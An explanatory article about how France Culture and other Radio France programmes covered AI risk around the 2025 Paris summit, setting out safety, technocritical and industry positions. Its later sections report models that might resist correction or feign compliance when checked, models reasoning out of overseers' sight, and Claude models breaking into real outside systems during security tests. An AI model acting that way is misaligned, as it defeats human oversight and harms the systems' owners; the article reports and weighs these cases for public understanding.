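# AI risk debates on France Culture's "Le Meilleur des mondes" around the 2025 Paris summit

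## The programme and the Paris summit

*Le Meilleur des mondes* is a French radio programme on technology and society. The journalist François Saltiel launched it in September 2021 on France Culture, the ideas and arts station of Radio France, the national public broadcaster. Each Friday evening Saltiel hosted an hour-long discussion, usually with three guests, and the dangers of artificial intelligence were among the subjects. Those dangers were also on the agenda of the AI Action Summit, which gathered governments, companies and researchers in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. By then the programme was no longer in France Culture's weekly schedule, and it seems not to have covered the summit on air.

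### Friday at nine, 2021 to 2024

In its brochure for the new season, France Culture (2021) said the programme's purpose was to put the future up for debate and question the new technologies "qui reconfigurent notre société" (that are reshaping our society). In the same brochure, the station's director, Sandrine Treiner, described it more narrowly as a magazine about the uses of digital technology. The broader description leaves room to discuss whether anyone should have built a technology, as well as whether people use it well or badly. This difference in scope recurs in the debates about AI.

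The programme's title is also the French title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the 1932 novel about a state that keeps its citizens docile through breeding, conditioning and a pleasant drug. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who argued in his *Théodicée* (1710) that God had created the best of all possible worlds. Voltaire mocked the idea in *Candide* (1759), where the tutor Pangloss insists through one disaster after another that everything is for the best. In its announcement, France Culture played on the double meaning, suggesting that only a thin line separates the promise of a better world from Huxley's.

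Saltiel came to the subject from journalism. When the programme launched, Saltiel also worked for *28 minutes*, a current-affairs programme on the television channel Arte, taught at Panthéon-Assas University, and had recently published a book on the "contactless society". The station as a whole had just under 1.6 million daily listeners at the time, though that figure gives little indication of how many listened to a Friday night debate.

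The format stayed the same for three seasons. In January 2023 vmagnin (2023), in *Un podcast hebdomadaire sur notre dystopie quotidienne*, recommended the programme to readers of a French free-software site as a weekly podcast on "our daily dystopia". Four days later the station announced that Saltiel would stream live on Twitch from 8.30 to 11 p.m., so that viewers could question the guests before and after the hour on air, according to Satellifacts' trade-press notice *France Culture* (2023). For 2023–24 France Culture (2023) kept the programme on Fridays from 9 to 10 p.m., added a repeat on Saturday night, and gave Saltiel a short daily technology column, *Un Monde connecté*, in its breakfast programme.

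### What became of it

France Culture's (2024) full weekly schedule for 2024–25 does not include *Le Meilleur des mondes*. The station had moved its weekday block of society magazines from 9 p.m. to 8 p.m. and kept those on education, the environment and justice. On Fridays, Nora Hamadi's *Douce France*, a new programme about life around the country, replaced Saltiel's programme in the block. Fiction, poetry and readings filled the 9 p.m. hour. Saltiel kept the morning column, in a three-minute slot at 8.52.

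*Le Meilleur des mondes* had no slot in the season's schedule, so it could not have run weekly debates around the summit. The schedule was only a plan and doesn't rule out a special edition or a web-only episode, but anyone who attributes a France Culture debate about AI in February 2025 to the programme would need evidence. Its episodes on AI are more likely to be found in the three seasons from 2021 to 2024.

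Saltiel got a full hour back the following year. France Culture (2025) introduced *La Fabrique de l'information* ("The Making of News"), on Fridays from 2 to 3 p.m., as a new programme about how newsrooms and online creators produce information and how disinformation works. The block of society magazines had moved again, to the early afternoon, and the new programme took its Friday slot. France Culture did not present it as a successor to the old one, but the format is similar. An edition on media ownership in the April 2026 listings of Apple Podcasts' *Technologies* page ran for just under 59 minutes, with Saltiel and three guests. The programme still discusses AI, now as a question about information. BETA's *Jérôme Hergueux on France Culture for Wikipedia's 25th anniversary* (2026) recounts that in a January 2026 edition on Wikipedia, Hergueux, a researcher at the French national research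 centre CNRS, argued that generative AI (systems that produce text and images) threatens the encyclopedia's open model.

The podcast feed, the file through which apps fetch new episodes, makes this history less clear. Pod Engine, an independent podcast directory, lists *Le Meilleur des mondes* with a first episode on 2 September 2021 and a latest one on 30 October 2026. Yet the listing describes a programme about media narratives and the shaping of opinion, and its October 2026 episodes cover music criticism, disinformation in the Brazilian election and a documentary about Israel. *La Fabrique de l'information* probably inherited the older programme's feed while the directory kept the old name, though France Culture may instead have revived the title for the season that began in autumn 2026. The directory counts only 82 episodes, far fewer than five years of weekly broadcasts would produce,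 but this is weak evidence of a break, since vmagnin had noticed in 2023 that listeners could download only the last two months of episodes. The schedules are better evidence. They show a whole season between the two programmes, which a simple change of name in 2025 does not explain.

### From Bletchley Park to the Grand Palais

The Paris meeting was the third in a series. The British government held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Delegates discussed the danger that someone might use such systems to make weapons or mount cyberattacks, or that people might lose control of them. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

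South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen AI companies made voluntary promises to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a system if they could not keep its risks below them. The hosts also put innovation and inclusion on the agenda alongside safety, so the broadening that critics later blamed on the Paris summit had already begun.

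France took it much further, organising the work under five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became one part of "trust". The new word in the title, "action", suited a host that wanted the meeting to produce projects and investment rather than focus on worst cases. Announcing its own day of special broadcasts, France Inter (2025), another Radio France station, described the summit as a gathering of experts and decision-makers to promote ethical AI in the general interest. It also described a Europe that meant to become a responsible technological leader in the face of American and Chinese competitors. Both ethics and industrial rivalry also featured at the summit itself.

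The summit concluded a week of related events. On 6 and 7 February researchers met for the conference "AI, Science, and Society", which Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) presents as the summit's scientific days. On the 7th the magazine Usbek & Rica staged a mock trial at the Sorbonne, with a court, witnesses and exhibits, on whether AI could save the planet; its booklet for the evening was *Y a-t-il une IA pour sauver la planète ?* (2025). France and India then co-chaired the main meeting at the Grand Palais exhibition hall. Pillaudin (2025), reporting for the art press, described some 1,500 guests talking beneath giant screens of AI-made artworks, and found few concrete announcements for the arts, although culture was one of the official themes.

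Money got far more attention. On the eve of the summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI systems. The money was to come from private and foreign investors over several years, with no comparable sum from the French budget. The United Arab Emirates pledged €30 to 50 billion of it and the Canadian investment firm Brookfield €20 billion. Macron compared the total with Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre project that Donald Trump had announced in January. France has about a fifth of the population of the United States, so the two figures are close per head. At the summit, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, added a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the European Union. Current AI, a new foundation for public-interest AI, started with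 $400 million.

### The declaration and the two refusals

About sixty countries, including China, India, Japan and most of Europe, signed the non-binding closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". They undertook to widen access to AI in poorer countries, avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on work, make AI environmentally sustainable and coordinate its governance. The text lists "safe" and "secure" with "open" and "ethical" among the qualities AI should have, and refers back to the commitments made at Bletchley Park and Seoul. It contains no warning of catastrophe like the one in the 2023 Bletchley Park declaration.

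The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the declaration, for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI, not AI safety, and warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States thus objected to the whole idea of international rules in the spirit of the text. The British government said that it agreed with much of the declaration, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not say enough about the harder questions of national security. Taken at face value, this means Britain thought the declaration did not take the dangers seriously enough. A less charitable reading is that Britain did not want to break with the United States. The British explanation was too short to rule out either reading.

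People who already distrusted the AI companies were unhappy with the summit for largely unrelated reasons. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who has long warned of the risks of its technology, called it a missed opportunity because governments had not faced up to how soon very powerful systems might arrive. The philosopher Éric Sadin considered it propaganda and organised a counter-summit in Paris, where private- and public-sector employees, journalists and people from the arts described what AI was doing to their work. India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and named it the AI Impact Summit.

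### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. French speakers often call it *IA forte* (strong AI), in contrast to "weak" AI, which does a limited range of things. People apply different tests for AGI, so two people can disagree about whether it is near while agreeing about what every existing machine can do. On 4 February 2025, Sorbonne University's AI centre, SCAI, posted a notice of a France Culture broadcast on the subject. *Professors interviewed in a France Culture podcast* (2025) raises the question of whether a shared definition exists, then describes a system that would surpass the human brain, which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. According to the notice, a machine able to do everything a human does should also be able to open a door or pick up a glass, and would therefore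 need a robot body. This is a much harder test than intellectual work alone.

Existential risk is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of human control. Loss of control includes futures in which people survive but can no longer correct the systems that run their affairs. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. It can fail because the makers state the wrong aim, or because training gives the system a different aim from the one they stated. Present harms are damage that people attribute to AI already in use, such as surveillance, job loss, energy demand and concentration of power.

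Three kinds of speaker debate these terms. One group, AI-safety advocates, believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so they want it slowed, tested or restricted. Many are computer scientists, and some helped build the technology they now warn about.

Technocritics question not only how people use a technology but also the power relations and way of life it brings, even if nobody misuses it. In La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), the philosopher Anne Alombert traces a question of this kind back to Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates asks what writing will do to memory once people can store their knowledge outside themselves. Alombert, who credits the philosopher Bernard Stiegler with this reading, wants to ask the same about today's machines and how a change in the medium that holds knowledge affects the mind and a shared culture.

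Industry figures build, sell, fund or speak for AI products. In France they tend to stress usefulness and national independence, as Arthur Mensch of the Paris company Mistral AI does. Amodei belongs to both this category and the first.

Safety advocates and technocritics both want to restrain the AI companies, but one reason they don't ally is that they disagree about how the companies describe their products. Safety advocates take seriously the prospect that AI will soon outdo people at most intellectual work, and their alarm depends on it. To many technocritics that prospect sounds like advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. They also object that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. Safety advocates reply that these harms are real but worse ones may still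 be coming, and that preventing those requires acting before they happen.

Safety advocates and technocritics also disagree about what would count as success. If a company solved alignment completely, so that its system did exactly what its owners wanted, a safety advocate would consider much of the danger gone, though the owners' intentions would still matter. For a technocritic, the trouble might only be starting, because a few firms would control a perfectly obedient tool and everyone else would have to live in the world they made with it. Both can oppose a plan like Macron's €109 billion investment, the safety advocate because of its speed and the technocritic because of its electricity use and dependence on foreign capital. But they would disagree about a safety test that let construction go ahead once the system passed.

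## The episodes, their guests and what was said on air

Only the recordings of *Le Meilleur des mondes* can show whether an AI-safety advocate, a technocritic and an industry figure ever debated one another on the programme. Guests, their employers and a podcast directory have posted some information online about Saltiel's broadcasts. It identifies only one edition of the original programme by date and guest, from June 2022, and none about the dangers of AI. This is too little to count how often each camp appeared or to conclude that the three never met.

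The traces give a partial picture of how Radio France's stations discussed AI around the summit, mostly on other programmes. The philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès lists the June 2022 edition on his website as an interview with Saltiel entitled *Philosophy and contemporary technology*. In *Deepfake* (2025), the Lille computer science laboratory CRIStAL advertised a researcher's radio appearance. The other entries in the table come from the Sorbonne notice, the France Inter announcement and the Wikipedia item mentioned earlier.

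| Date | Programme | Subject | Guests named | Views on AI given in the source | Type of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 June 2022 | *Le Meilleur des mondes* | Philosophy and contemporary technology | Pierre Cassou-Noguès, philosopher | None | Guest's own page |
| 4 February 2025 | Almost certainly *La Science, CQFD* (France Culture) | Weak and strong AI | Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Sorbonne University; Giada Pistilli, Hugging Face; Axel Cypel, engineer and author | None | University notice (SCAI) |
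| 10 February 2025 | *Le 5/7* (France Inter) | Special day on AI | Frédéric Worms, philosopher | None | Advance announcement (France Inter) |
| February 2025 (notice dated the 28th) | *La Science, CQFD* | Deepfakes | Patrick Bas, CRIStAL | None | Employer's notice (CRIStAL) |
| 16 January 2026 | *La Fabrique de l'information* | Wikipedia at 25 | Jérôme Hergueux, CNRS | Generative AI and concentrated data threaten an open commons | Employer's summary (BETA) |

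### Strong AI, a week before the summit

The broadcast of 4 February 2025 is the closest match to a debate on AI risk at the time of the summit. SCAI's notice doesn't name the programme, but it was almost certainly *La Science, CQFD*, France Culture's weekday science programme. *Le Meilleur des mondes* was off the schedule that season and had previously aired on Fridays, whereas 4 February was a Tuesday. The broadcast also featured researchers explaining a robotics experiment, which suits a science programme. CRIStAL's notice shows that the same programme also covered deepfakes at about that time.

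SCAI's English notice gave the title as "From Weak AI to Strong AI: Paranoia". This may be partly a pun, since *paranoïa* ends in IA, the French abbreviation for AI. Even so, it puts anyone who is worried on the defensive before the discussion starts. The notice's awkward English suggests that SCAI translated a text by France Culture, in which case the framing came from the station.

The notice opens with three news items: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was suggesting that strong AI might arrive that year, Trump had announced $500 billion for the sector, and China had joined the race. The first two are imprecise. When an interviewer asked in November 2024 what there was to look forward to in 2025, Altman named AGI, but in a January essay he was more guarded, predicting only that the first AI "agents" might join the workforce that year. The $500 billion was Stargate's target for private investment,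 not public money. A passing mention of the stock market probably refers to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had set off a steep fall in American technology shares the week before.

After the news, the guests are asked whether people agree on what strong AI is, whether its arrival is scientifically plausible, and whether the concerns about it are justified. This order makes the concerns seem to depend on whether strong AI will arrive. A safety advocate's concerns partly do, though a system could be dangerous well before it matched a person at everything. Software that writes programs and sends messages can do damage without a physical body. A technocritic's objections hardly depend on strong AI, because they apply to the AI that companies already sell.

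The robotics item addressed the notice's claim that a machine equal to a human would need a body. Laure Soulier, a lecturer at Sorbonne University, and the doctoral student Salim Aissi explained how they had combined a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning. A language model learns a good deal from text about which actions make sense in which order, such as turning a handle before pulling a door. Reinforcement learning improves a system by trial and error, rewarding successful attempts. Together they could let a robot start from sensible guesses and correct them through practice. In its notice, SCAI describes this as a difficult problem that the team was still working on, which tempers the notice's opening talk of strong AI within the year.

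The three main guests don't fit neatly into the three camps. Ganascia, a professor of computer science, had published a book in 2017 against the "myth" of the singularity, the supposed moment when machines escape human control. A scientist who doubts that forecast is not a safety advocate, and not necessarily a technocritic either. Pistilli worked in the industry, as an ethicist at Hugging Face, which hosts and distributes AI models, but that same month co-authored a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. The notice mentions only Cypel's training as a mining engineer and work as an author and speaker on AI. None of the three came from an organisation that campaigns on existential risk.

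The notice lists the guests and the questions but not the answers, so it doesn't show whether Pistilli argued for restraint on air or whether Ganascia conceded part of that argument.

### Deepfakes and a day of programmes

The *CQFD* edition on deepfakes dealt with a present harm. CRIStAL says realistic fake images, video and sound have been spreading online for about ten years, and it lists two questions for the programme: how people make them and what tools can counter them. People can discuss both without agreeing on a definition of AGI. The subject also suits a researcher such as Bas, who can explain a detection method without taking sides on whether companies should have built the generators.

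For 10 February, when the summit opened, France Inter planned a special day on the promise and difficulties of AI. Its announcement lists medicine, ecology, journalism and ethics. It doesn't mention the danger of losing control of AI, though a guest could have raised it under ethics. Worms was scheduled as the first guest, at 6.20 a.m. An advance programme is weaker evidence of what aired than a notice published with a recording, because guests cancel and producers change their plans.

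Saltiel may well have spoken about the summit that week in the daily three-minute morning column. In its 2023–24 brochure, Radio France introduced the columnist only as the producer of *Le Meilleur des mondes*, so someone who remembers "Saltiel from *Le Meilleur des mondes*" discussing AI on France Culture in February 2025 may be remembering the column rather than a debate.

### Saltiel's own guests

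Cassou-Noguès spoke to Saltiel on Friday 17 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI risk became a regular subject of French news. The entry on *Philosophy and contemporary technology* describes the broadcast as an interview and mentions no other guest, although the programme usually had three. It does not report what was said. As a philosopher of technology, Cassou-Noguès could have questioned the way of life that digital devices bring, or talked about something else, so the entry does not show that a technocritic took part in a debate on AI.

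Hergueux discussed Wikipedia in a January 2026 episode of *La Fabrique de l'information*, "25 Years of Wikipedia: A Utopia in Resistance". According to BETA, the economics research centre that publicised the appearance, Hergueux described Wikipedia as a digital commons (a shared resource that its users maintain) run by volunteers without central direction, and contrasted it with commercial platforms dominated by large technology companies. Hergueux cited the concentration of data in a few private hands as a further threat alongside generative AI, and argued that such commons need defending.

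BETA doesn't explain how the damage would happen. The usual argument is that AI companies train their systems on Wikipedia's articles, then answer people's questions directly. Fewer people visit the site, so fewer become editors or donors, and the articles the systems depend on slowly get worse. Whether or not Hergueux put it that way, the complaint is about who holds power over knowledge, which is a technocritic's question, and it concerns a present harm rather than extinction.

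Even here, BETA's summary covers only one side of the conversation, leaving out Saltiel's questions and any replies from other guests. It does not show that an industry figure or a safety advocate was in the studio. An industry figure might have answered that AI companies also bring Wikipedia's content to people who would never have opened the site, and a safety advocate might have found the whole subject too minor.

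The directory Pod Engine lists five recent guests on its page for *Le Meilleur des mondes*, including the music journalist Christophe Conte and the Israeli journalist Gideon Lévy, but it also states there that the programme does not typically have guests. It bases both statements on automated analysis of episodes, and the contradiction is a good reason not to use it to count who appeared.

### Finding out who met whom

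A complete guest list would at least show who was in the studio together. Radio France now publishes one every month for programmes that contribute to its news coverage. Its *Baromètre du pluralisme* (2026) for April covers 1,849 different people on three stations and gives a professional category, programme, date and broad themes for each appearance. Radio France says the aim is to let people check the diversity of guests and opinions. France Culture makes a similar claim in its 2025–26 brochure, calling itself a place of dialogue at a time when public debate is polarising.

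Such a list lets a reader reconstruct a panel. On 1 April 2026, for example, the France Inter phone-in *Le téléphone sonne* had two guests from the press, Héloïse Lhérété and Michel Eltchaninoff, and four members of the public, identified by first name. The themes were "science and technology" and "society". The list doesn't give the subject, which could have been AI. Radio France also attached "science and technology" to a philosophy programme with the cyclist Guillaume Martin-Guyonnet and the philosopher Jean-Luc Marion, and to several days of a history series. Searching for AI debates by theme would therefore return many unrelated programmes.

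The professional categories are no better as a guide to opinion. "Academics and researchers" would cover a computer scientist who fears extinction and another who thinks the fear absurd. In February 2025 Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, so a single label would have omitted one of his jobs. The list, which AI generates and people check, also contains errors. It puts a "Florence", with no surname, among the French politicians on the phone-in of 2 April. She was more likely a caller, like the Florence it lists among members of the public five days later.

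Placing a guest in a camp therefore requires something the guest wrote or said around the time of the broadcast. Alombert, the philosopher who traces technocritical questions back to Plato, is an easy case. Alombert's publication list includes a June 2023 article in the newspaper *L'Humanité* whose title declares that there is no artificial intelligence and proposes the term "digital automata", to break with "advertising ideologies". Alombert also sat on the Conseil national du numérique, which advised the French government on digital policy, from 2021 to 2025, so a table of guests that gave only university posts would omit that a technocritic was also a government adviser. The publication list is not evidence, however, that Alombert appeared on Saltiel's programme. The names of the guests on the 4 February 2025 panel are certain, but it is unclear which camps they belonged to.

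Pod Engine offers transcripts of 49 of the 82 episodes in its listing, but all 49 may belong to the newer programme. That programme began in September 2025 and, as a weekly, would have produced about fifty editions by the end of October 2026, allowing for a summer break. The sample transcript on the directory's page is also poor. It turns a French conversation about music journalism into broken English and does not identify the speakers. One speaker goes through "all the arcades of the Maison Disque", which was probably *arcanes de la maison de disques*, the inner workings of the record company. That mistake does little harm in an anecdote about Paul McCartney, but in an argument about whether AI could escape human control, a lost "not" would reverse a guest's position. Without speakers' names, a reader could also attribute a safety advocate's claim to the person attacking it.

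Volunteers at April, a French free-software association, transcribe radio programmes by hand, name the speakers, and publish the transcripts on the site *Libre à lire*. Such a transcript would be enough to follow an argument from Saltiel's first question to the last reply, though judging tone and interruptions would still require the recording. In January 2023 vmagnin found that listeners could stream every edition since the first from the programme's page. If Radio France has kept them there, the most promising episodes to check for a discussion between the three camps are those from the season and a half between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the summer of 2024.

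## The guests' arguments in writing, and how they have fared

Of the guests on France Culture's strong-AI broadcast a week before the summit, Pistilli had the most specific proposal in print. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Pistilli and three colleagues at Hugging Face ranked AI systems by how much control the user gives up. The levels run from a model that only processes text to one that writes and runs new code without anyone checking. They argued that the risks to people rise with each level, and they saw no clear benefit in the highest. They cited a 1980 false alarm in which American warning computers reported a Soviet missile attack and people averted a crisis by comparing different sensors.

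This argument doesn't depend on AGI or a machine with bad intentions, but it covers only one kind of product and doesn't extend to extinction. People who argued elsewhere are better sources for each camp's full case: Maxime Fournes and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie for the safety advocates, Alombert and Sadin for the technocritics, and Benoît Tabaka of Google France for industry. There is no evidence that any of the five took part in *Le Meilleur des mondes*.

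### From capability to a pause

Fournes worked in machine learning for about twelve years, including time running a research team at the investment firm Two Sigma. Fournes stopped in 2022 to think about where the work was leading, and now heads Pause AI, which campaigns for a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced systems. In an interview for Télécom Paris alumni's *IA et société* (2026), Fournes starts from the stated goal of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is to build a system that can do whatever a human expert can. Fournes argues that the more capable the system, the more dangerous it is in every field it affects, through malicious use, loss of control or damage to society as a whole.

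Fournes describes the findings of AI-safety research as fairly unanimous on this point, which overstates the agreement. People who think the danger is remote rarely make a career of studying it, so a consensus within the field is weaker evidence than it seems.

The speed of progress is easier to check, and people who dismissed it as a sales pitch in early 2025 were wrong, at least about software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put that length at up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025, a month after the summit, it was about an hour. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the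 newer one comes from a harder set of tasks, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision. METR chose tasks with checkable answers for this measurement, but it also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

The safety argument next holds that nobody understands these systems well enough to predict them. Engineers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, but they cannot tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has criticised two common remedies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind they rate highly, which may reward an answer for looking right. Segerie argued in a 2023 essay that interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside the model, was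 a poor bet for catching a deceptive system in time. The notice for a talk Segerie gave in Paris, ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), describes a widening gap between what the technology can do and the means of controlling it.

Later evidence mostly supports Segerie. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one of the main things human overseers can inspect. But Segerie may have been too pessimistic about interpretability. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated in October 2026 that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have a single main function, whereas the standard view is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. This makes individual neurons easier to interpret, but it doesn't yet let anyone predict what the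 whole model will do.

The argument then turns to loss of control. If training gives a system an aim slightly different from the intended one, and the system is capable enough to plan, it has a reason to resist correction, because a corrected system would no longer pursue that aim. It might also behave well as long as people are checking. One AI-company researcher has warned that the next generations could seem to follow instructions without really complying, according to Becker (2026), in *C'est une IApocalypse !*, a Radio France newsletter.

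The usual objection to warnings about AI risk is that they are science fiction. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit for Macron, told members of parliament the week before it that experimenting with AI helps people see it as a concrete tool rather than science fiction. As of September 2026, the best test of that reply is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued the task recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

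So loss of control has happened in a limited sense, because AI systems did serious things outside the boundary their makers thought they had set. But the models were pursuing their assigned task, and the cases are far from a permanent loss of control. A technocritic could add that people chose to test the software's ability to break into computers and misconfigured the test, and that a story about an escaped AI distracts from the company's own decisions.

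Incidents like these can't establish how likely extinction is. Becker reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. His estimate is a judgement, not based on any record of comparable events. Even ten safe years would not refute it, because an estimate only slightly above 10% still makes survival much more likely than extinction.

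### A treaty, and what it would leave out

Fournes's case for a treaty rests on the race between companies and between countries. OpenAI has to release a product before Google does, so safety research gets cut for lack of time. If the United States regulated alone, work would continue in China and the danger would only move. A pause therefore has to be international and should last until there are sufficient guarantees about safety and governance. Fournes calls the objection that nobody can stop AI a self-fulfilling prophecy that the companies encourage. A limited group of people builds these systems, and other people can make them stop. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the United States and China would check on each other. Advocates of a treaty usually answer that the largest systems need enormous data centres and chips from very few suppliers, which inspectors could track.

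Pause AI tries to build public support so that politicians considering a treaty know voters would back it. It is a small organisation for that aim. Its global arm had received about €700,000 since 2023, some €150,000 of it from individuals, and had a large gift from the Future of Life Institute, the American group behind the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

Segerie asks for something narrower than a pause. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Segerie initiated, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that nobody may use it for. Twelve Nobel laureates have endorsed the call, according to ai-phi. While a pause stops all development above some level of capability, each red line forbids one thing. The call's examples include handing AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons, building systems that copy themselves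 without human approval, and mass surveillance.

The call's inclusion of surveillance offers a practical answer to the technocritics' complaint that talk of extinction crowds out present harms, because one agreement can cover both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence about public opinion after reading a few headlines, but much weaker evidence about how ministers divide their limited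 time at a summit.

### A badly posed problem

In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, on 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit, Alombert made a deeper objection than competition for attention, arguing that public debate frames the whole problem badly, starting with its vocabulary. Words such as "intelligence", "learning" and "agent" attribute mental powers to products, which prepares people to believe in a superintelligence about to overtake them. Alombert calls that belief a mythology and traces it through Silicon Valley's transhumanists, who hope to surpass human limits by technical means, to the 2023 open letter. Alombert therefore sees the letter, which safety advocates regard as a warning about the companies, as an expression of the companies' ideology.

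The reasoning comes from two earlier French philosophers. Gilbert Simondon complained in 1958 that people imagine the robot as a double of man, with a soul and a separate existence, although humans design, build and use it. Georges Canguilhem argued in 1980 that scientists had legitimately used the computer as a model of the brain, but that advertising had then taken over their metaphors. He thought this hid the people who make decisions behind the anonymity of the machine. If a company says "the AI" refused a loan or dismissed a worker, nobody seems to have made the decision.

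A safety advocate can accept all of this and still be worried, because a system that breaks into computers is dangerous whether or not it has a mind. Alombert says explicitly that Simondon and Canguilhem give no grounds for denying the risks. In 2026 Alombert told Télécom Paris alumni that asking whether software is intelligent makes no more sense than asking whether a chair is sitting down. METR's measurements don't bear on that point, because they record which tasks a model completes, not whether it thinks. They are, however, evidence against dismissing the companies' forecasts as pure fantasy.

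Alombert asks instead what happens to people when industry automates expression. In the *Phaedrus* myth about the invention of writing, an Egyptian king warns that people who rely on written marks will recite things they don't understand. Alombert thinks text generators extend the problem from memory to expression, because someone who lets ChatGPT write loses practice in recalling, imagining a reader and finding words. The models also favour the most probable phrasing, so unusual expressions disappear. As their output fills the web, it becomes training material for later models, whose output is more uniform still. Finally, the texts are fluent whether or not they are true, and commercial recommendation systems spread whatever keeps people watching.

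Jean-François Colonna, an engineer writing in the same alumni magazine, gives a good example of ChatGPT's fluent falsehoods. Late in 2024 he repeatedly asked it who had written "L'étroite moustiquaire" ("The Narrow Mosquito Net"), a non-existent book whose title sounds like *Les Trois Mousquetaires*. It named a different author almost every time, including Marguerite Duras and Jean-Paul Sartre, and added accurate biographical details. An earlier absurdity he had collected, a "middle theorem" of Fermat to go with the "little" and "great" ones, reached France Culture through Alain Finkielkraut, Étienne Klein and Olivier Rey. Colonna now warns against relying on that example, which dates from May 2023, because the systems have improved so quickly. Their errors seem rarer, or harder to catch.

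Alombert's claim that these systems cannot produce anything new, which explicitly includes science, has held up less well. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and the company published a computer-checked version of the proof. Besides training models to continue text in a likely way, developers now reward them for reaching answers that a program can verify, which can favour an improbable route if it works. The worry about uniform prose may still hold, because no program can verify that prose has a distinctive voice.

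Alombert attributes these harms to near-monopolies that develop digital technology for automation and data collection, not to the technology itself. Wikipedia, which Hergueux defended on Saltiel's later programme, is the counterexample, because contributors argue over each article under public rules and anyone can correct it. Alombert would like industrial policy to favour small, specialised models with controlled training data, and asks whether general chatbots are ecologically sustainable and whether citizens want them. The second question is about what kind of life people prefer, which capability tests don't measure.

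### The counter-summit and the figures

Sadin made a related case through witnesses at a counter-summit. Sadin and the journalist Éric Barbier held it at the Théâtre de la Concorde on 10 February 2025, while delegates were gathering at the Grand Palais. Sadin considers it childish to blame only the technology companies, since employers and public institutions adopt AI to cut costs, and billions of individuals adopt it because it makes life easier and entertains them. This view is less comfortable than Alombert's, because changing who owns the technology would not solve the problem. Sadin puts four harms first: pupils give up writing, and with it part of learning to think; teachers no longer see the purpose of their job; machine-made music fills streaming services; and office jobs are destroyed by the hundred thousand.

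The jobs figure has the right order of magnitude for the United States. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had attributed to AI, *Fortune* reported in December 2026. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people without announcing it, so the true number could be lower or higher. Either way, it is small for the US labour market, where unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs linked to data centres were 319,000 above trend. But a translator who has lost her clients can't easily take one of those jobs, and neither figure measures what worried Sadin's witnesses about the work that remains.

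Investment figures support the technocritics' complaint about concentration more strongly. According to plans *Fortune* collected in October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to make as much as $740 billion in capital investments that year, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of that is for AI, but the four companies' planned spending for one year is still several times Macron's entire €109 billion plan.

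### The case for building

Tabaka put Google's case to the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee on 5 February 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), another witness, the foreign ministry adviser Julien Nocetti, divided opinion about AI into techno-optimists and alarmists who stress existential risk. These two groups leave out technocritics, although several deputies later asked the kind of questions a technocritic would ask.

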